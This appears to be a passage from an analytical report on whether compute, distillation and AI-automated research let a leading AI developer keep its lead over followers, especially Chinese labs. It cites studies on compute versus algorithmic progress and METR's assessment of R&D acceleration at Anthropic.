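Losing access might also change what Chinese companies work on. A former ByteDance researcher told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that some labs had distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in July 2024 that China would always be a follower if it didn't move from imitation to original work.

In July 2026, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models. As paraphrased by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he reasoned that distillation essentially reproduces what Claude can already do, so ByteDance could keep closing the gap this way but would struggle to get ahead. Hindustan Times reported that he acknowledged the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance has other income, so it can offer weaker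 models for a while.

Zhang's admission suggests that distillation matters at least in the short run, but the ban is an imperfect test. The Information reported a different motive for it, which was to avoid angering the White House. AI Under Heaven also notes that ByteDance had prohibited distilling closed models since 2023. If staff had followed that policy, the new ban should have changed little. Nobody seems to have published how far ByteDance's models have slipped, or whether its own research has begun to compensate.

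Smaller companies could hardly afford the same choice. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. China will also need time to become independent in chips. It has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to push companies towards domestic chips, but only a fifth of the advanced memory made by the Chinese manufacturer CXMT is usable.

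### How much room a lead gives for slowing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that the American lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than this lead, he wrote, projects in those countries "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

ChinaTalk replied in December that the measured lag is the wrong number for this decision, because it depends on help that a slowdown would reduce. The relevant number is seven months plus whatever time China gains by following. That is a good answer to Amodei's worry about China pulling ahead, since the follower in the table above needs 13 months to pass the leader even after a full stop. It is a weaker answer to the fear that China will soon have a model as dangerous as the best American one, because a follower can match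 the leader by copying.

Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough, so people can call any lead too small. When Qian visited Washington, several people said the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when asked how far.

Parrack thinks America's real advantage is its compute, not a few months of research. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If four American companies split a ninefold national advantage equally and China put all its chips into one project, each company would have only 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project. At 13-fold yearly growth, that is worth less than four months. The Chinese project would still start behind, but the American companies would have much less time to slow down.

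Even by the longer estimates, the leader couldn't slow down indefinitely without losing its lead. At half pace, a 13-month unaided lead would be gone in about two years, or sooner if export controls failed. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with rules for American companies and then trying to expand them into an international agreement.

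## Whether compute or technique decides the frontier

Parrack's view that compute is America's real advantage depends on developers being unable to make up for missing chips with better technique. Neil Thompson and other researchers at MIT have tested this in two ways. One team compared hundreds of finished models and found that compute mostly determines which model is best, while technique determines how little compute others need to match an older one. Another team trained old and new designs side by side and found that the most important techniques help more at larger scale. Both results suggest that a follower with little compute is at a disadvantage, but both have weaknesses, so the disadvantage may be smaller than the headline numbers imply.

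### Separating compute from technique

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson published *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* in February 2026. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

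The log-odds of a score *y*, after subtracting what random guessing would earn, are ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)). On this scale, going from 50 to 73 percent counts as much as going from 73 to 88. The period effect measures improvement that all developers share, across three periods that make up the two and a half years. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, meaning better data, engineering or teacher models that let one company get more out of the same compute than another. The team estimated it separately for ten major developers and grouped the rest by size. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

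A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. To express any other effect as compute, one asks how much extra compute would have added the same amount:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789)

The effect for the last period is 0.692, so a developer in early 2023 needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute to reach a given score as one in late 2024. Microsoft's developer effect is equivalent to about 60 times as much compute and DeepSeek's to 2.3 times, both compared with small developers. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release period, one at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

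### Why the best models depend on compute and the cheapest on technique

Mertens and colleagues used the regression to explain two changes. First, the best score rose from 30.2 percent, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Second, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 percent got smaller, going from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
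|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By the team's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, which more than accounts for its higher score. The −1.3 means GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 was relative to other Meta models. The team attributes 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute, with the share rising from 77 percent for Llama 2 to 88 percent for GPT-4.5.

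In the second comparison, the compute needed fell fiftyfold. Shared progress accounted for a factor of 7.5 and Nvidia's advantage over Google for a factor of about 10, which together are enough to explain both the saving and a slightly higher score. With small developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold, but the paper gives no details of that calculation. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into the smaller one. The compute count leaves out the larger model's training, so it understates the compute Minitron required.

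Shared progress adds the same 0.7 in both columns. For a developer aiming at a fixed score, that is a large reduction in the compute needed. At the frontier it looks small because it comes on top of a 5,000-fold increase in compute. The two comparisons also select different kinds of model. The smallest model to pass a threshold is bound to be unusually efficient, while the best model only has to score highest, which a rich company can achieve even if it uses compute wastefully.

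If a follower has the leader's methods but a sixteenth of its compute, the regression predicts log-odds 0.95 lower for the follower. It would score about 69 percent where the leader scores 85. To match the leader, it would need methods sixteen times as efficient. The data include differences that large (Microsoft's efficiency factor is 26 times DeepSeek's), but they are most striking among small models.

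### How reliable the frontier result is

The 77 and 88 percent figures depend on the amount of compute at which counting starts. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if one counts only compute above roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would give about 62 and 84 percent. The table doesn't need a starting point because it compares two models directly.

The figures for closed models are more worrying. Mertens and colleagues took compute estimates for 16 models from a website, LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. One of the models is GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Its estimate is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model notable for using a lot of compute. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, still most of the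 2.5 total.

The team also repeated the analysis without those estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model. Compute again seemed to account for most of the improvement, contributing 1.5 of the roughly 1.8 by which V3's log-odds exceeded Llama 2's. But this calculation puts V3's training at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is the result of counting all of its parameters instead of only the active ones. The correct figure is about 3.3 × 10^24, eighteen times lower. With that figure and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the improvement, and better technique of one kind or another accounts for the rest.

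This mistake matters because V3 is the best-known case of a follower catching up. GPT-4.5 came out two months later and scored 84.6 percent to V3's 73.2. The regression's slope implies that closing that gap would take about eight times V3's compute, but LifeArchitect estimates that GPT-4.5 used 1,200 times V3's compute. Either the estimate is far too high, or OpenAI got remarkably little for its extra compute. OpenAI still had the better model, probably because of scale, but V3 had come close with much less compute.

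The study also excludes reasoning models, because training compute doesn't include the compute they use while answering. Adding back the ten excluded models makes frontier progress depend less on scale, although compute remains the largest factor. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models are versions of 211 base models, and a fine-tuned version normally gets the same token count as its base. Across the whole sample, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation is unrelated to compute, date or developer.

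Results are similar on a second benchmark of hard competition mathematics. Compute's share of the best score was 73 percent, compared with 75 percent on the first benchmark, and shared progress was worth 11× instead of 7.5×.

The team also split 122 models from major developers into halves by training compute. Applying the conversion formula to each half gives shared progress of 1.7× for the smaller models and about 50× for the larger ones. Each half has only 61 models, and errors in the compute estimates could easily inflate the 50× figure. Still, one would expect this pattern if new methods helped large training runs more than small ones.

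### Techniques that gain with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025, tests this with experiments. Hans Gundlach, the lead author of *Meek Models*, worked with a larger team to train small language models of two designs on web text. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier ones. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can access every earlier token directly.

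At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed six times as much compute as the transformer to predict text equally well. At about 10¹⁷ it needed 28 times as much. A simple curve through those two points is

gain ≈ 6 × (compute / 10¹⁵)^0.33

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.2. Extending their own fit to the largest training runs of 2017, Gundlach's team estimated a gain of about 91×.

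Most of the later refinements the team tested showed no such pattern. The team trained a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to their early versions, including the way the model tracks word order. The retro version fell behind by about 1.3× at every size, well below the 3.6× predicted by multiplying the gains from separate tests of the components.

The other improvement that grew with scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Developers who followed influential advice from 2020 put too much compute into the model, and a 2022 paper showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Small models lost little under the old advice, but Gundlach's team calculates that by 2025 the correction made the largest runs nearly 10× more compute-efficient.

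Altogether, the team estimated that methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if one follows the growth in leading developers' compute. The move to transformers contributed 846× and the corrected advice almost 10×, leaving only about 2.6× for everything else. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) contrasts this with a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, for which the same methods were worth only 155×. (One passage in the original paper gives about 20× at this scale, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

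These are long extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters. In a revised version, the team lowered its total for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×, and its sensitivity tests gave totals from 485× to 35,860×. The team also concedes that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. An earlier study of speech models found that changing a model's design alters the benefit of scale, while other earlier experiments found little effect.

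### A developer whose budget never grows

The 21,400× gain is about 3.5× a year, close to the usual estimate for pre-training. The 155× gain is only about 1.9× a year, and most of it came from the switch to the transformer, which was worth about 60× at 10¹⁸ FLOP in the curve above. A developer that had already switched gained about 2.6× over the next eight years, or roughly 13 percent a year.

These rates say how long a follower would have to wait for better methods to make up a tenfold shortfall in compute:

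| Rate of improvement | Gain per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Along the historical growth in compute | 3.5× | 1.8 years |
| At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9× | 3.7 years |
| At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, after switching to transformers | 1.13× | 19 years |

An estimate of how long a small developer must wait could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten if it uses a rate of progress measured on ever larger models. Even the same series of models can give different rates, depending on the baseline. Gundlach's team considers a series of modern transformers, each larger than the one before. The methods seem to improve 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with plain transformers, because only the compute is growing.

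The 19-year figure is too pessimistic because it leaves out better data, distillation and post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also guesses that core algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, but it attributes a large role to data. In its comparison of GPT-2 with nanochat, better algorithms saved about 5× and better data about 8×. Together they saved about 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year, at a scale where anyone can train a model for under $100. The split between algorithms and data is guesswork, but the models and their prices are real, and they show that small developers have gained a good deal from technique.

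Some data improvements may favour small developers. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering out poor text helps only when compute is scarce, because a large enough training run does best on unfiltered data.

### What newer methods suggest

Gundlach's team did not test mixture-of-experts models, but took a 2× gain from the literature and assumed it was the same at every scale. Forethought points to two papers with larger estimates, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both papers find that the gain grows with compute. Their estimates are far apart, but if the trend is right, even more of past progress depended on scale.

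A follower like DeepSeek can still use methods that need scale. Its final run for V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a hundred times the larger of those two scales and well within the range where a mixture of experts helps. Josephson treats V3 both as evidence that developers can advance with restricted hardware and as an example of methods that need scale. These views are consistent because DeepSeek was short of compute only by the standards of American companies. V3's final run used about four times as much compute as Meta had used for Llama 2 70B. We can therefore learn little from V3 about what a university group or a start-up with a few dozen chips could do.

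In Josephson's own experiments, three techniques that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5× on a small test model, which suggests what such a group could get. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up computation without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in operations was probably less than 3.5×. He argues that techniques that need scale can give 10× to 50× or more, but that some do nothing for small models or make them worse. His example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which rarely ran short of memory, so its value became clear only as models grew.

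If that is typical, a developer without large experiments may not recognise a good idea when it has one. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, disagrees. He thinks researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and he notes that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are now at full frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than outsiders have. Josephson seems right about start-ups and universities, but several Chinese developers can run experiments of that size.

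The largest gap in the evidence concerns reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a curve relating its benefit to compute, as Gundlach's team did for the transformer. Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from success, and small models stop improving at a lower level. But it calls the question deeply uncertain. A clean experiment would be hard to design, since reinforcement learning comes after many other choices about data and training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well the resulting skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

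A follower that can distil the leader's models may largely avoid this problem, but one without access to their outputs would face the full disadvantage of being small.

### A follower with ten or a hundred times less compute

Serious followers usually have compute within two orders of magnitude of the leader's, a much smaller gap than the one between 10¹⁸ FLOP and today's largest runs. If a new method gives the leader a 10× gain, and that gain changes with scale as the transformer's did, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about 4.6× and one with a hundredth about 2.1×, so both would benefit from adopting it. If the leader's gain is only 3×, the first follower would still get 1.4×, but the second would do better with the old method.

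Recent methods may not depend so strongly on scale. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After allowing for differences in level, a single slope relating task length to compute explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent after a correction for how each developer balanced model size and data. If one family had much better methods that helped mainly at scale, its slope should have been steeper. However, both are transformer families from about the same time, and the paper does not treat two families as decisive.

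Mertens and colleagues tested whether the benefit of compute changed between 2022 and 2025. Their central estimate implies that newer methods gain about 1.8× with every tenfold increase in compute, not far from the transformer's 2.2×. But the statistical error is larger than the effect, so the data are also compatible with no change. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varied, but they noted that the compute needed might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

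The follower's lag is longer if the gains from better methods depend on compute. The lag formula gave 12 months for a sixteenfold compute gap, assuming that compute grows 5× a year and that methods improve 3× a year at every scale. If the gain from methods grows with compute as the transformer's did, the sixteenfold gap acts like a gap of 16^1.33, or about 40-fold, and the lag is ln 40 / ln 15, or about 16 months. If methods improve only because compute grows, the follower has to wait until its own compute has grown sixteenfold, which takes 21 months.

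| How much of the yearly 3× depends on scale | Lag without follower-only savings | Follower-only saving needed for a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3.7× |
| As much as for the transformer | 16 months | 5.3× |
| All | 21 months | 6.7× |

The more methods depend on scale, the more compute Chinese developers must be saving through distillation and other help from the leader to stay only half a year behind, and the further they would fall back without that help. ChinaTalk estimates that they would then be 13 to 14 months behind. That estimate is near the top of the table, so it could be several months too low if recent methods depend on scale as the transformer does.

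The table assumes that the follower's compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's. The follower then eventually reaches the scale at which each method becomes useful, and by that point the method should be easy to spot. Forethought considers what would happen if nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. A badly built transformer might now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× rather than the 1,000× of a good one, but researchers could still hardly miss it. A leader that keeps such a method secret may therefore delay a well-funded follower only until the follower's own experiments are large enough to reveal it.

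## Whether compute for research and deployment could make a lead last

Developers need compute not only to train models but also to run them, both for customers and, increasingly, to do research. A follower that copies a leader's model cheaply still has to pay to run the copy, and it can't distil a model that the leader doesn't release. Compute could therefore protect a lead even where cheap training erodes it. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up research at one leading developer, but it doesn't yet suggest that the speed-up sustains itself or that followers are falling further behind because of it.

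### How six months could become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to take complete control of the world. He argued that the answer depends largely on how long the project's lead is compared with the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. If it lasts months, either outcome is possible.

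Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its models become able to do most of its research. Superintelligence is another 24 months away at the ordinary pace. The follower reaches the same starting point six months later and then speeds up by the same factor. (The numbers are invented.)

| Pace once AI does the research | Leader reaches superintelligence | How far the follower has got by then | Follower reaches superintelligence |
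|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Month 24 | Three-quarters of the way | Month 30 |
| Twice as fast | Month 12 | Halfway | Month 18 |
| Five times as fast | Month 4.8 | Not yet at the starting point | Month 10.8 |

The lag is six months in every row, but in the last row the leader reaches superintelligence before the follower's research has sped up at all, and is then the only one to have it for six months. Whether the leader could dominate everyone in that time depends on how quickly it could turn better AI into weapons, money or political power, some of which might take longer.

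A follower with fewer chips might also speed up less. If it moved at only twice the ordinary pace while the leader moved at five times the ordinary pace, it would arrive in month 18 and its lag would grow to 13 months.

### Running as many copies as the leader

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third as many as training on one. A developer can therefore generate about 3*D* tokens with the compute it used to train the model on *D* tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 44 trillion tokens, enough for over four billion answers of 10,000 tokens each. The real number would be lower, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text. So a follower that can train a model can also run it on a large scale, though the leader can run far more copies.

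Distillation does less to close this gap than the gap in training compute. In the lag formula, a follower-only saving of 3.7× on training shrank a sixteenfold compute gap to about fourfold. But if the follower's model is as large as the leader's, each token takes as much compute to generate, and the gap in compute for running models is still sixteenfold. A follower can distil into a smaller model, but so can the leader. Some followers' models also need far more tokens for the same result, so they take more compute to run.

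*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, offers a way to put a value on the extra copies. It treats the amount of useful work a developer gets from AI researchers as

effective AI labour = inference compute × e^(γ × capability)

with capability measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Older estimates imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Sixteen times as much inference compute is then worth ln 16/γ, or 9 to 18 points, and at 14 points a year that is 8 to 16 months of progress. A follower that matched the leader's model exactly, but had a sixteenth of the compute to run it, would get only as much work done as the leader could with a model 8 to 16 months older.

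That is a rough guide, because the estimates of γ combine two studies of different tasks and model generations. It also applies only to work that can be divided among many copies. Sixteen copies might search a program for security flaws almost sixteen times as fast as one, but they would help little with a customer's simple question.

A follower with less inference compute can also serve fewer customers, so it has less money for its next model. In the economists' model, better AI models bring in revenue, which buys chips that help make the next models better. Given their estimate of how much capability rises with compute, this loop could sustain an acceleration by itself if each extra point on the capability index raised a company's budget by more than about 15 percent. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic's growing well above that rate. If the index rises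 14 points a year, threefold growth is about 8 percent per point, roughly half that threshold, even if better models caused all the growth.

But most AI companies still fund their spending mainly with investors' money, so a follower with fewer customers isn't necessarily short of funds. The leader can also run out of chips. Leicht describes Anthropic as so short of compute in 2026 that it looked for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, but doubts there is enough compute for that growth to continue. Customers that a leader can't serve may buy from a follower instead.

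### When models do the research

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. (It must have started below 1 percent.) If such models discover better methods, those methods produce better models, which can then discover more. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about whether the term requires full automation or only some feedback. The economists instead ask when the acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster without any more people or chips. That happens if

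return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of methods on capability > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists set this term at 1. The third term comes from studies of how capability rises with compute, in which multiplying effective compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds around 6.5 index points. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more index point must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

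The economists estimate about 9 percent since the first coding agents, based on what AI engineers report about their own productivity. The product is then about 0.6, so progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding people and chips. This is a rough calculation, and the 9 percent seems to have been rising. In METR's July note on the paper (2026), two of the authors say that data, compute or experiments could end an acceleration early. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

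The revenue loop makes this conclusion less secure. The economists' full condition adds the strengths of the loops together. The revenue figures above imply a strength of about 0.5 for the revenue loop, and adding the 0.6 from research brings the total close to 1. The inputs are far too uncertain to tell whether the total is above or below 1, and the revenue loop works only if a company can buy the chips.

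An acceleration that eventually fades could still be large enough to matter. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum in which AI takes over all AI research, but the feedback is only 0.7 times as strong as it must be to sustain itself. The first year still brings 3.5 years of progress with no additional compute. Progress would be fastest at the start, so a leader that automated its research six months early would make over 21 months of ordinary progress before the follower began automating. The calculation depends on guesses about how much research full automation would add, but it shows that feedback as weak as 0.6 could still produce a large lead.

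### Whether experiments would hold research back

A thousand AI researchers may be no better than ten if they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here a measure of how well research labour can replace experimental compute. If the two start out equally important, a common formula for research output is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

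where *L* is labour, including AI labour, and *E* is compute for experiments. Suppose AI increases labour a hundredfold and experimental compute stays the same:

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 2 | 30× |

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(L × E).)

Nobody knows the value of σ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they helped write, calls the results inconclusive.

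One argument against a severe bottleneck is that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. By the economists' figures, training a model as good as GPT-2 takes about 700 times less compute than it did in 2019, so the same chips can now run about 700 such experiments instead of one. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully and find bugs before they waste a run. This argument works well if small experiments are a good guide to large ones, as Tom Davidson believes.

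If small experiments don't reliably predict what works in large training runs, researchers have to test ideas near full scale, and experiments become more expensive as those runs grow. The economists say it is unclear whether this happens. Larger runs do make it easier to spot methods whose gains grow with scale.

Much past progress in methods depended on growing compute, so methods might improve more slowly if nobody could get more chips. But Forethought argues that each increase in scale makes some ideas work that didn't before, so a leader whose compute stopped growing at a very high level might still have many good ideas left to find. Progress at much smaller scales is a poor guide to how many would remain.

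A developer could learn something about σ without running an experiment. The economists suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone hardly helped but doubling both helped a lot, compute would be the bottleneck.

A bottleneck in experimental compute would make a fast takeoff less likely, but it would also make chips more important. At σ = 0.5, a follower can't make up for missing experiments by using more AI researchers, so a leader with more experimental compute has an advantage that is hard to match. At σ = 2, a follower could make progress with fewer experiments, but it would still need chips to run its AI researchers.

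### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most direct evidence. Over 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates an overall acceleration of about twofold but thinks it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

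METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. By that estimate, Anthropic's models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. For now, researchers mostly use the models as assistants, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. Compute could still have contributed to the speed-up, since AI assistants also need chips to run on.

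Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said they worked up to 12 times as fast with the newest model, but METR considers that very weak evidence.

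METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

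METR's finding is compatible with the economists' 0.6 because METR measured how much faster progress has become while Anthropic was adding people and chips, and the economists asked whether progress would keep accelerating without more of either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. One year's data with an interval this wide is weak support for such an extrapolation.

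The figures also show how little of the leader's progress followers can see. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Its public documents had given a speed-up of 1.7×, and including newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9×. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and not a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's researchers can already use the unreleased models, which followers can't distil.

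### Why followers might still keep up

Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Commercial secrecy alone may explain the redactions, but his remark implies that Anthropic thinks rivals could copy at least part of what it does. Any of its employees could take that knowledge to a rival.

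Unlike distillation, stealing an unreleased model's parameters would close the capability gap overnight and give the follower the leader's best AI researcher. But the follower would have only its own chips to run it on. With a sixteenth of the leader's inference compute, it would have a sixteenth of the AI labour, and the leader would probably pull ahead again unless the follower kept stealing. Leicht expects the risk of theft to make developers avoid running their best models in data centres with poor security, which would make a large stock of chips harder to use.

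Followers can automate research too, partly with models that the leader sells. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable, but they suggest that people outside the leading company also benefit. The lead depends on how much more the leader speeds up than its followers do. If the leader worked at 1.9 times its old pace and a follower at 1.5 times, the leader would gain only about 27 percent in speed relative to the follower, much less than its own 90 percent speedup.

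The leader may also run into diminishing returns first. In other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, each further improvement has required more research than the last. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts the same for AI. It argues that more agents and compute will bring more friction and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

The economists describe how a spurt could end. Suppose a system spends half its compute on each of two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's compute use by 99 percent reduces the total by slightly less than half, and further improvements to it save almost no more compute. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast. If a follower reached the same limits a few months later, the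 leader would not be far ahead.

An acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, and progress on such work may be enough to speed up AI research. But the leader's models might not improve as fast at running a business or planning a military campaign. The leader could then have a large advantage in software and hacking but lack the broader one that Bostrom had in mind.

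Shortages of power, money or chips would slow everyone's training and experiments. If a shortage stopped all developers from expanding, the leader would keep its existing advantage in compute. A shortage that mainly affected the biggest data centres would help followers catch up.

### Signs that compute is becoming decisive

If research compute were making a lead self-reinforcing, the lag in months, which is the usual measure of the lead, would be slow to show it. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and begins to progress at 1.9 times its old pace, while the follower continues as before. After a year, the follower's best model matches one that the leader had less than nine months earlier, so the measured lag has grown by only about three months. But the gap in capability has grown from six months of ordinary progress to almost 17, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's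 current level at its present pace. A better early sign would therefore be a gap in test scores that grows over several releases, measured on private tests and with internal models included.

Comparing several followers would help identify why a lead lasted. If rivals with as much compute as the leader kept up, while followers with similar skills and access but far fewer chips fell behind, compute would be the likely reason. If even rivals with equal compute fell behind, secret methods or an earlier start on automated research would be more plausible explanations. METR had detailed data from only one company, so outsiders can't yet make this comparison for internal models.

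A third sign would come from the share of research spending that goes on running AI models. In the economists' model, the effect of capability on research equals γ times this share, if companies spend efficiently. With γ at 0.3, reaching the 15 percent threshold requires a share of about half, and with γ at 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. No company publishes the share, but the economists think it is still low. If the 9 percent estimate were right, the same formula would put it at 30 to 60 percent already. So either γ has risen with newer models or engineers overestimate how much AI helps them.

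A wider Chinese lag would be hard to interpret, because American restrictions on distillation and rented chips came into force in the same months that Anthropic's speed-up became visible. Those restrictions should widen the lag whatever happens to automated research. Rivals in the United States are a better test because they still have large supplies of chips. If they begin to fall behind a leader whose training compute is growing no faster than theirs, and those with the least research compute fall furthest behind, then research compute is probably the reason.
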